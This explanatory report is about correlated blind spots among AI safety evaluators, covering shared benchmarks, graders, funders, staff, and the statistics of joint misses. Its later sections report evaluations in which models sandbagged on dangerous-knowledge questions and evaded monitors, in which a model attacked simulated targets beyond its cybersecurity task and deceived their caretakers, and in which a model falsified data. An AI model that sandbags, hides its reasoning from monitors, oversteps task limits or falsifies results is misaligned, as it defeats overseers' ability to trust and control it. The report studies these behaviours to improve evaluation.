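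Readers may not recognise a shared benchmark because developers report the same test in different ways. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared several reports with STREAM, a checklist of what to disclose about chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, while the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Even a single model can have several scores on the same test. On the virology questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's run, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as correct. SecureBio left refusals out and reported 57.8%. A reader who found these figures in separate documents could easily mistake them for three independent pieces of evidence.

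Competitors can also share **test software**. Petri, which Anthropic first released in 2025, uses one AI model to simulate situations and test how another behaves. Anthropic used it to compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute used an internal version of Inspect Petri to build its simulated cybersecurity tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which other AI models generated the responses of the computers Astra was attacking. The two versions may differ considerably, but a weakness in their common design, such as simulated computers that a model can easily recognise as fake, could affect both a government's test of one developer's model and another developer's test of its own.

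**AI grading models** judge whether answers are harmful, often because there are too many for people to read. SecureBio's test of safeguards uses a jury of AI models to identify "soft" refusals, where the model replies without giving real help. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor were scored the same way, so a mistake by the jury could affect both results. OpenAI does not name the models in the jury, so outsiders cannot tell whether other evaluators use them. OpenAI also graded much of Astra's behaviour with its own earlier models. For example, it used GPT-5.4 Thinking to find where Astra reasoned about how its answers would be graded. There is less evidence that developers share graders than that they share benchmarks, mainly because system cards give so little detail about grading.

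**Threat models**, which are accounts of who might cause harm and by what steps, determine what evaluators look for. OpenAI developed three detailed scenarios for biological weapons, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and showed them to selected third parties for feedback. Outside experts might well spot an error in such a scenario, but if they design tests around it, they will be testing for threats OpenAI has already thought of.

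Funders can spread a threat model more widely. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations requires new benchmarks to be relevant to global catastrophic risk. That is a reasonable priority for a funder with limited money, but researchers who want a grant will propose tests for the dangers on its list. Other harms get less consistent attention. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami et al., 2025) describes assessments of bias, privacy, environmental costs and labour practices as uneven.

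Evaluators often share **funders** too. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research, SecureBio, FAR.AI, FutureHouse and Faculty, which supplied biology tasks for the 2025 Anthropic card, among the grantees in a single round. Two of the five evaluators named in OpenAI's card for Astra are on that list. The grants paid for particular projects, such as Apollo's work on monitors that detect scheming, and not for the tests of Astra.

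The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, more than six times Longview Philanthropy's $60 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI, gave nothing that year but expected to give $250 million in 2026. If much of that goes to evaluators, more of them will depend on money tied to a company whose models they may have to test.

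A common funder probably influences which tests exist more than how carefully anyone runs them. Two grantees with the same funder can use quite different methods. Evaluators can also have financial ties through investments. Epoch AI, a research group that evaluates models, holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

**Staff and training** are harder to trace than money or software. People who learn to test models in the same few places probably pick up similar ideas about what makes a good test and take them to new jobs. One documented move, from Anthropic to METR, became part of a public argument in September 2026.

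### The dispute over personal ties

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives saw the existing safety groups as too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics also singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a serious danger.

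The complaints involved particular people. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier labs. A spokesperson added that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials replied more generally that the research community has always been small and close-knit and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

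METR's replies are about conflicts of interest, where an evaluator has some reason to go easy on a developer. The point about funding is persuasive on that question, because an organisation that takes no money from developers has none to lose by publishing bad news, though it can still lose their cooperation. The point about timing is narrower, and rebuts only the suggestion that the investigator's husband held the board seat during the investigation.

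Shared blind spots are a separate problem, because they don't require anyone to be biased. An evaluator with no financial or family connection to a developer may still have read the same papers, learned the same methods and come to worry about the same dangers as the developer's safety team. The reply that the field is small supports this concern, since people in a close-knit community are likely to make the same assumptions.

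Hiring from developers also has advantages. A former Anthropic employee knows how such a company trains and monitors its models, and may notice weaknesses in a safety claim that an outsider would not know to ask about. But they may also accept some of the company's assumptions without noticing. The public facts about this one move don't show which effect is larger.

People from other fields might ask different questions. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary with the prompt. These concerns matter to an organisation that has to rely on the software, but someone mainly worried about catastrophe could easily give them less attention. Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients, so it has a commercial reason to find existing tests inadequate.

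Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. That would bring in testers with different training and employers, but Curi reports that some people think this is unlikely to happen because the companies compete fiercely.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that evaluators' own proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation include recusal, under which a person with a conflict steps aside. Recusal could address a conflict arising from a marriage or a recent job, but the replacement would probably come from the same small community and have much the same training. It could also remove the person who knows the developer's systems best.

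## What it means for blind spots to be correlated

Replacing one evaluator with another from the same small community helps only if the new evaluator catches flaws the old one would have missed. That depends on how many flaws each one misses and whether they tend to miss the same ones.

An evaluator's miss rate is the share of models' real flaws that it fails to find. A blind spot is a class of flaw that the evaluator's procedure would probably miss in any model that had it. Suppose evaluators A and B both miss 20% of flaws. A misses about a fifth of the flaws in each class, perhaps because it happened to choose the wrong prompts. B finds every flaw in four of five equally common classes and none in the fifth. Only B has a blind spot. A can catch much of what it missed by running more tests, but B would miss the fifth class however often it repeated its procedure.

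Two evaluators have correlated blind spots when they miss the same flaws more often than their separate miss rates would predict. If each misses 20% of flaws for unrelated reasons, both will still miss about 4% of them. If they never missed the same flaw, their misses would be negatively correlated.

A checker is independent only in relation to a particular party. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that the same checker can be independent of one party and correlated with another. Ghanem also notes that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. An evaluator who studies a developer's own results before choosing what to test may lose some independence in the same way.

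### Other reasons for matching results

If five system cards all report no sign of a flaw, correlated blind spots are only one possible reason.

The models may really share flaws and strengths, because developers train them on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine leading models. At least 62% of the programs had security vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. An evaluator that reported the same weaknesses in all nine would be right. Similarly, if none of five models has a certain flaw, five clean results are correct. An evaluator can miss a flaw only in a model that has it, so nobody can identify correlated blind spots without knowing which models have the flaw.

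Similar models also make a shared blind spot more dangerous. If five models each had an independent 30% chance of a certain flaw, the chance that all five had it would be about 0.2%. If common training data meant that either all of them or none had the flaw, that chance would be 30%.

An evaluator may also find a flaw and then play it down or leave it out of the report, perhaps to keep a developer's business. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, keep this apart from missing the flaw in a model of how an AI reviewer might check another AI system. They multiply the chance that the reviewer catches a flaw the system missed by the chance that the people in charge then report it. Two of their cases show the difference:

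| Who runs the review | AI reviewer | Flaws caught | Catches reported | Flaws caught and reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm | Same model family as the system | 9.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| In-house team | No trained components in common | 85.9% | 60% | 51.6% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these values for illustration rather than measuring them, but the arithmetic shows why an honest outside firm can be a poor remedy for a blind spot. The firm catches very little, even though it reports nearly everything it does catch.

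Results can also match because evaluators asked the same questions, as OpenAI and SecureBio did when both ran the virology test on GPT-6 Astra. Their agreement makes the scores more trustworthy but does not expand what the test covers.

Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a similar gap between accuracy and coverage. A company recorded digital fingerprints of the contents of 3,413 web addresses, but had to set 82 aside because its software might have read only part of the file. Each fingerprint was accurate for the part the software had read. Two programs that stopped at the same size limit would produce the same fingerprint for such a file, even though neither had read the rest.

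### Several evaluators of one model

Blind spots can be correlated across several evaluators of one model, or across one evaluator's tests of several developers' models. The consequences differ, so it helps to calculate them separately.

For two evaluators of one model, let pA and pB be their miss rates, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their misses. Then:

chance that both miss = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

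The first term is the chance that both would miss if they were independent. The second is what correlation adds. When both miss rates are 0.2, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.16 × ρ:

| Correlation | Both miss | B misses a flaw that A missed | Chance of the flaw after two clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 60% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 100% | 17% |

The last column is calculated assuming that the model had a 50% chance of the flaw before anyone tested it, and that neither evaluator raises false alarms. One clean result cuts that chance from 50% to 17%. A second cuts it to 4% if the evaluators are independent, but only to 11% if the correlation is 0.5, and not at all if the correlation is 1.

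When miss rates differ, a correlation below 1 can be just as bad as a correlation of 1. Suppose A misses 10% of flaws and B misses 40%. They can both miss at most 10%, so the highest possible correlation is about 0.41, which may look moderate without the miss rates. At that value, B misses everything that A misses, so hiring B as well as A catches no more flaws and wastes money.

For larger groups, a useful summary is the effective number of evaluators, which is how many fully independent evaluators a group with correlated misses is worth. Ghanem and Al-Bander take the formula from survey sampling, where people who resemble each other add less information than the same number of unrelated people. Suppose n evaluators all have miss rate p, and every pair has correlation ρ. The share of the group that misses a flaw varies from flaw to flaw, with this variance:

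variance = p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

For independent evaluators the variance is p(1 − p) ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Four evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6, independent ones. Ten are equivalent to about 1.8. If ρ is the correlation, the effective number never rises above 1 ÷ ρ, which is two here, however many evaluators a developer hires.

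The same problem affects other kinds of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

### One evaluator of several developers

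Suppose five developers have each trained a model with the same flaw, and each model gets one outside test with a miss rate of 0.2. If five independent evaluators run the tests, the chance that all five miss the flaw is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about one in 3,000.

Now suppose one evaluator tests all five models with a procedure that either always finds a given kind of flaw or never does. A miss rate of 0.2 then means a 0.2 chance that this flaw is of a kind the procedure cannot find. If it is, all five tests miss it, so the chance of a simultaneous miss is also 0.2.

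Real procedures probably fall between these extremes. A tester may think of better prompts on some days than on others, or get a version of one model in which the flaw is easier to find. Reliability engineers describe these intermediate cases with the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. For evaluators, β is the share of misses that are common-cause misses, in which several tests miss a flaw for the same reason, such as a shared method or grading model.

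If p is the miss rate, the chance of a common-cause miss is β × p. When there is no common-cause miss, each test can still miss on its own, with a probability q that brings the total back to p:

p = βp + (1 − βp)q

chance that all n tests miss = βp + (1 − βp)qⁿ

If each test has a miss rate of 0.2 and half of its misses come from the common cause, βp is 0.1 and q is about 0.11. The chance that all five tests miss is then about 0.10, nearly all of it from the common cause.

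| Arrangement | All five miss | Some miss | None miss | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent evaluators | 0.00032 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| One evaluator, half the misses common-cause | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |
| One evaluator, always hits or always misses | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |

The expected number of misses is five times 0.2, or one, in every row. Sharing an evaluator makes the developers' results more alike without making the average developer's test any worse. This raises both the chance that all five miss the flaw and the chance that none do.

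Mixed results are more useful if developers share their findings. With independent evaluators, at least one of the five will almost certainly find the flaw, and the other developers can then look for it in their own models. If the finding stays confidential, developers could still release up to four models with the flaw.

Even a small common cause can account for most of the cases in which every test misses. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the international safety standard IEC 61508 puts beta factors for programmable electronics of diverse design at roughly 0.005 to 0.05. Even at 0.05, the chance that all five tests miss would be about 0.01, some 30 times the chance with independent evaluators. An AI evaluator that reuses its questions and grading model for every client could easily have a beta factor above 0.05.

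The same formula applies to several evaluators who use a common method on one model. If each has a miss rate of 0.2 and half their misses are common-cause, the chance that they all miss a flaw is at least 0.1, however many evaluators there are. With two evaluators whose misses are independent, the chance would be 0.04. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue more generally that one reviewer who has nothing in common with the others can be worth more than any number of similar ones.

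### When experience makes up for sharing

An evaluator that works for five developers sees more models than one that works for a single developer. If it finds an unusual flaw in one model, it can look for that flaw in the next. Suppose this experience cuts its miss rate from 0.2 to 0.1. The expected number of misses across five tests then falls from 1 to 0.5. But the chance that all five tests miss is 0.1 if they always succeed or fail together, and about 0.05 if half the misses come from a cause that all five tests share. These chances are roughly 300 and 150 times as high as with five independent evaluators who each have a miss rate of 0.2.

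Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a simultaneous miss is than separate ones. If a miss at one developer does one unit of harm, five independent evaluators that each miss the flaw 20% of the time allow one unit of harm on average. The experienced evaluator misses the flaw at all five developers 10% of the time and catches it at all five otherwise. It does equally badly on average if a simultaneous miss does 10 units of harm, which is twice the harm of five separate misses.

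The harm from a flaw that produces wrong answers about tax law probably just adds up across models, and the shared evaluator is the better choice. But if a flaw lets one attack work on every leading model, customers would have no safe model to switch to, and anyone using AI to defend against the attack might be relying on a model with the same weakness. For flaws like that, a factor of two seems easy to exceed.

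These calculations assume that each developer has only one evaluator. When each has several, sharing them widely can be an advantage. In the earlier example of four developers and four evaluators, the evaluators either formed two clusters, each with two evaluators serving two developers, or all worked for every developer. Suppose all four models have the same flaw and each evaluator's procedure either always finds it or never does. The flaw goes undetected in all four models only if all four evaluators miss it, which is equally likely in both arrangements. If each evaluator independently has a 0.2 chance of missing it, the probability that all four do is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016.

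In the clustered arrangement, each developer has two evaluators and misses the flaw with probability 0.04. When every developer shares all four evaluators, this probability falls to 0.0016. Sharing the same pool more widely therefore helps individual developers without making a simultaneous miss more likely, as long as the evaluators have time to test every model equally well. The risk of a simultaneous miss rises when sharing shrinks the pool, for example if five developers who might have hired five evaluators all hire the same one.

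### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Even evaluators with different questions, software, funders and staff would probably miss some of the same flaws. The classic evidence comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and using the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, most of them would seldom be wrong at once. The Airbus A310 already used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much.

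Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other.

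Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers accepted it. Every student got a different set, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from every program. The researchers accepted 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. They then ran all of them on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

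Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed, and on two of those tests eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson report a Z-score of 100.51 for the number of shared failures, which implies that about 126 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

They found that version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million tests, and that version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures had been independent, the two versions would probably never have failed on the same test. Yet the correlation between their failures is only about 0.59, the highest value their different failure rates allow.

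Some of the student programmers had made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle the points form, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot about 180 degrees. As a result, one version failed 231 tests and another failed 37 of those same tests.

The same mistake does not always cause failures on the same tests. Four students wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers after rounding. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but only eight tests made more than one of these versions fail. Two evaluators could likewise share a mistaken assumption but rarely miss the same flaw. They could also miss the same flaw for different reasons.

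Knight and Leveson found that about half the faults involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone. Another possibility is that compilers and ordinary testing remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones behind. Similarly, a developer's own tests of an AI model may remove the flaws that are easiest to find, so the remaining flaws may be disproportionately hard for all outside evaluators to find.

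The experiment used only one problem, the programs were at most 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson say they do not know whether the result extends to other programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same design with AI agents as the programmers, and Ghanem reports that two such repeats found substantial shared failure.

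Correlation reduces the benefit of a second opinion but rarely removes it completely. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three of the 27 versions, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

### Why hard flaws defeat independent evaluators

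Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even when their authors have no contact. They gave every possible input a difficulty, defined as the share of all programs people might write that would fail on it. If two programmers work independently, the chance that both programs fail on a particular input is the square of its difficulty. But users do not know in advance which input will come next, so they need the average of those squares:

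chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the chance that both would fail if failures were independent. A variance cannot be negative, so the real chance is at least that high. The two are equal only if every input is equally hard.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies this reasoning to people looking for faults in a single program, which is much closer to what evaluators do. Here, a fault's difficulty is the chance that a given procedure fails to find it.

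Suppose there are ten equally common classes of flaw in AI models. Eight are easy, and an evaluator misses them 5% of the time. Two are hard, and an evaluator misses them 80% of the time. The average miss rate is 0.2. If two evaluators each apply this procedure separately, the chance that both miss a random flaw is:

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13

That is more than three times the 0.04 expected if the evaluators' misses were independent. The evaluators may never have met, and one evaluator's result on a particular flaw doesn't affect the other's. But when the first evaluator misses a flaw, the chance that the flaw is a hard one rises from 20% to 80%, which raises the second evaluator's chance of missing it from 20% to 65%.

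Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their version of the beta factor assigns zero correlation to reviewers with no shared components, although such reviewers would still find the same flaws hard to detect. Removing shared questions and grading models can therefore reduce correlation without eliminating it.

With more than two evaluators, it also matters whether the correlation comes from a common cause or from differences in how hard flaws are to find. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation figure could capture how versions fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example in which every reviewer misses 10% of flaws and every pair has a correlation of about 0.44. If a common cause produces that correlation, nine reviewers all miss a flaw 4.64% of the time, almost exactly as often as three do. If difficulty varies smoothly from flaw to flaw, three reviewers all miss 3.20% of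 the time and nine only 0.94%. Data on pairs cannot distinguish the two cases, and neither can an effective number of evaluators, since it depends only on the correlation within pairs.

### Procedures with different weaknesses

Two evaluators may also find different things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods. In the later version for fault-finding, where A and B are two procedures:

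chance that both miss = A's average difficulty × B's average difficulty + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if flaws that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. In the example with ten classes, let each procedure still have two hard classes, but not necessarily the same ones:

| Hard classes in common | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|
| Two | 0.130 |
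| One | 0.074 |
| None | 0.018 |

When the two evaluators share no hard classes, the probability that both miss a flaw is below the 0.04 expected from independent evaluators, because each is reliable where the other is weak. Each evaluator alone still misses 20% of flaws.

Results as good as those in the last row may be rare. Littlewood and colleagues wrote in their 2001 review that nobody could then justify assuming a negative covariance between two versions of a real program. In their 2000 paper, they considered real gains more plausible for fault-finding, where people can deliberately choose procedures that target different faults. For example, someone who has read a program's code might then run it on realistic inputs. An AI evaluator could similarly try to provoke a model and also study its internal activity, but would still miss a flaw that leaves little trace under either method.

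A very weak procedure can have different blind spots from A's and still add little. Suppose procedure C misses 85% of the flaws in A's two hard classes and 95% of all other flaws. C is strongest where A is weakest, so the covariance is negative. But A and C together would miss about 17% of flaws, compared with 13% for two separate runs of A.

Flaws also differ in how much harm they do. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a procedure can be very good at finding small faults but poor at finding the ones that cause most failures, so they weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail. For AI models, a similar weighting would count a missed route to a biological weapon far more heavily than a missed tendency to flatter users. Two evaluators' blind spots could have a low correlation over all flaws even if both evaluators miss the most harmful one.

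To choose a good pair of procedures, a developer would need to know how often each one misses each class of flaw. Littlewood and colleagues found in their 2001 review that software engineers seldom knew this about their own methods, and that an overall miss rate could not replace it.

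## Evidence that shared reviewers miss the same things

Financial auditors are in a similar position to AI evaluators, and researchers have measured what happens when competitors share an auditor. A company pays an outside accounting firm to check its accounts. Four firms, the Big 4 (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), audit most large American companies, so rivals often have the same auditor.

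### House rules in financial auditing

Auditing standards are fairly general, so each large firm writes its own rules for testing accounts and interpreting accounting standards. Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe (2014), in *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability*, call these rules an audit style and argue that a firm following its own style will systematically catch or miss the same errors in all its clients' accounts.

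Two examples come from auditing. Ernst & Young once published sample wording that a company could use to disclaim the reliability of certain figures it had to disclose. Its clients were four times as likely as other national firms' clients to disclaim those figures, and they copied the wording almost exactly. The second example involves confirmed errors. When many American companies had to correct their accounting for leases, the rate of corrections differed systematically from one auditor's clients to another's. This suggests that some auditors had been applying a mistaken reading of the rules across their client lists.

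Francis and colleagues' own study measured how similar companies' accounts were, not how many errors their auditors missed. They looked at accruals, the part of a company's profit that has not arrived as cash. If a shop sells a sofa on credit, for instance, it counts the sale as income straight away and has to estimate whether the customer will pay. Estimates like this leave room for judgement, so an auditor can influence them. The researchers paired up American companies in the same industry and year, from 1987 to 2011, and calculated for each pair:

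gap = | accruals of company 1 ÷ its assets − accruals of company 2 ÷ its assets |

Across nearly 2.5 million pairs of companies, the average gap was 11.3% of assets. After controls for size, debt, cash flow and other differences, the gap was about 0.1 percentage points smaller when both companies had the same Big 4 auditor than when they had different ones. This difference is statistically significant but less than a hundredth of the average gap.

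The effect was larger in pairs that began with different auditors and came to share one because a company switched. Their gap shrank by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on how many years the researchers compared. Francis and colleagues estimate that a shift of 0.4 points would change the median company's operating return on assets (7.33%) by about a twentieth.

But when two companies stopped sharing an auditor, their accounts did not become measurably less similar, and Francis and colleagues say they cannot explain this. If the similarity came only from the auditor's house rules, some of it should have disappeared. Selection may explain it, as with news outlets that share writers because they already agree. A company may move to a rival's auditor as the two businesses become more alike. However, sharing an auditor made no significant difference to the gap in companies' cash flows,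 which are much harder to alter by interpretation. If similar businesses were simply choosing the same auditor, their cash flows would probably be closer too.

The researchers found no consistent effect among smaller accounting firms, perhaps because these firms have less money to spend on rulebooks and fewer staff whose work must be kept consistent. AI evaluators are mostly small, but many of their tests are automated. An automated test applies the same rules to every model more strictly than people following a rulebook could, so a small evaluator may resemble a Big 4 firm in this respect.

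Accountants generally regard the similarity as a good thing. The American accounting standard-setter gives comparability as the main reason for having standards, because investors need to compare companies' performance. An audit firm's house rules also reduce random mistakes by its staff. AI developers' customers get a similar benefit when one evaluator gives two models the same test. But the standard-setter also warns that uniformity is not the same as comparability, which requires that like things look alike and different things look different. Francis and colleagues leave open whether a shared auditor produces comparability or only uniformity.

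### Whether bad audits spread

Francis and Michas (2013), in *The contagion effect of low-quality audits*, tested more directly whether an auditor that fails one client also fails others. They studied the local offices of audit firms and counted an audit as low-quality if the client later had to correct overstated profits. When an office had one such audit, its other clients also had lower-quality accounts for up to five years. These offices were also likely to have new corrections among their clients over the next five years, so the firms were evidently slow to fix whatever had gone wrong.

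Later evidence from China, where audit reports name the people who did the work, traces the problem to individual auditors. *The contagion effect of low-quality audits at the level of individual auditors* found that people who had carried out a failed audit also did worse work for their other clients, in the same year and in other years. It found little evidence that their colleagues' audits were worse. If AI testing works the same way, recording which organisations developers share may not be detailed enough, because two developers could get different people from the same organisation or the same freelancer through different organisations.

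Neither study shows that the failed audits missed the same kind of error. An office that is careless about everything will miss many errors across all its clients, but a second careless office might miss different ones. The lease corrections are better evidence of a blind spot because they concern one type of mistake. Companies with something to hide may also look for lenient auditors, in which case bad audits would cluster without any auditor spreading them.

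### AI models as graders

Evaluators now use AI models to do much of their reading, and a grading model can apply the same flawed rule to thousands of answers. Adding a second grader from a different company helps less than it would if the two models made mistakes independently. Two 2025 studies, by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than their separate error rates predict. Kim and colleagues found that this overlap is high among the most accurate models, which evaluators would most like to use as graders. Goel and colleagues found that a model acting as judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own.

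Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether it is possible to tell in advance which models will fail together. They gave 38 models the questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. Some agreement would happen by chance, so they compared the count with:

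expected agreement = [pA·pB ÷ (pA + pB − pA·pB)] × h

Here pA and pB are the two models' error rates, and h is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match, estimated from the other 36 models. If both models are wrong 20% of the time and h is 0.4, the expected agreement is about 0.04. The final score is the agreement in excess of chance divided by the largest possible excess, so an observed agreement of 0.20 would give (0.20 − 0.04) ÷ (1 − 0.04), or about 0.17.

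To predict these scores, Tieman and Markou used replies to 100 unrelated chat prompts. They compressed each pair of replies with ordinary data-compression software, separately and then joined together:

distance = (size together − smaller size alone) ÷ larger size alone

If two replies each compress to 100 bytes and the joined text compresses to 130, the distance is 0.30. If the joined text compresses to 190, the replies share little structure and the distance is 0.90. The researchers then shuffled the bytes in each reply and removed whatever the shuffled versions could predict. The remainder reflected how the models ordered and built their text, rather than its length or the characters it used.

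Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after controlling for the models' capability and how similar their replies were in meaning. The average correlation was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. This modest relationship accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in the pairs' ranking. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers held this measure fixed. An evaluator therefore can't assume that two graders are independent just because their written explanations make different points.

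Choosing a varied panel of graders would probably help somewhat. When Tieman and Markou picked groups of five models for diversity on their measure, the groups' majority votes were wrong about a tenth less often than those of equally capable groups.

All of these benchmarks have fixed answers, and the researchers left tests of AI agents for later work. Judging whether an agent deceived its user is a different task, and agreement between graders is in one respect even less reassuring for it. Graders usually choose between only two verdicts, harmful or harmless, and in that case two graders that are both wrong about a transcript always agree.

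Suppose two evaluators test a model that deceives users. Each provokes the deception 90% of the time, and each one's grading model recognises it 80% of the time. Each evaluator alone therefore misses the flaw 28% of the time. If their results are independent, both miss it about 8% of the time. If they share a grading model that either always or never recognises this kind of deception, both miss it about 21% of the time. Most of those joint misses come from the shared grader, even if the evaluators wrote their tests independently.

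OpenAI has directly measured one such blind spot. It told GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to deliberately underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, which is known as sandbagging. Both models' scores fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then removed the instruction from the records and ran them through the first layer of the monitoring system it uses on its models, which caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model. A deliberate wrong answer looks much like an honest mistake, so any developer that relied on this monitor would probably have missed the sandbagging too.

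A second monitor, designed to look for sandbagging in the models' written reasoning, did much better on one of the two models. When OpenAI told the models to hide what they were doing, this monitor still caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. A specialised reviewer can therefore make up for a general reviewer's blind spot in one model but not in another.

### Different evaluators of GPT-6 Astra

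Nobody appears to have measured whether developers that share evaluators miss the same flaws more often than developers that do not. The closest evidence on frontier models comes from comparing what several evaluators found in the same model.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is useful here because it reports outside evaluators' findings in some detail. The comparison covers the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Irregular, which also published its own account. It excludes METR because the card does not name it as an evaluator.

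| Evaluator | What it looked for | Main result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Going beyond the limits of a cybersecurity task | Attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unprompted sabotage of AI safety research | No cases |
| UK AI Security Institute | Abilities that could help a model evade monitoring | Controlled its written reasoning as told in 93% of samples (GPT-5.6 Sol: 48%) |
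| Apollo Research | Strategic deception and sabotage | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
| Irregular | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems (GPT-5.6 Sol: 34) |

Most of these findings differ because the evaluators were looking for different things. Irregular reported that Astra could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in widely used software, but did not report whether the model stayed within its assigned task. The UK institute's result suggests that it sometimes does not. The two findings together are more worrying than either one alone, and a developer that hired only one of the evaluators would have missed the other's finding.

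The UK institute and OpenAI both tested whether Astra breaks its limits when a cybersecurity task is too hard, so their results offer the most informative comparison. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a public benchmark, and planted a tempting target nearby that was not part of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. The UK institute put Astra in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed. Astra attacked simulated targets on the internet in 12% of runs, in some cases after deceiving the simulated people who looked after them. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 runs in 500.

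OpenAI warns against concluding from its test that Astra stays within the limits of a task, because the test covered only two planted services. The UK institute's result shows that the warning was needed, and it is the best evidence in the card that a second evaluator can find what the first did not. It is less clear that OpenAI's procedure has a blind spot in the strict sense, because the two tests gave the model different opportunities to exceed those limits, and a model might well take one but not the other.

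The results on sabotage also differ, but chance could explain that. Apollo found falsified data in 0.17% of its runs. An evaluator that ran the same test 500 times would have about a 43% chance of seeing no falsification. More runs would make such a miss less likely.

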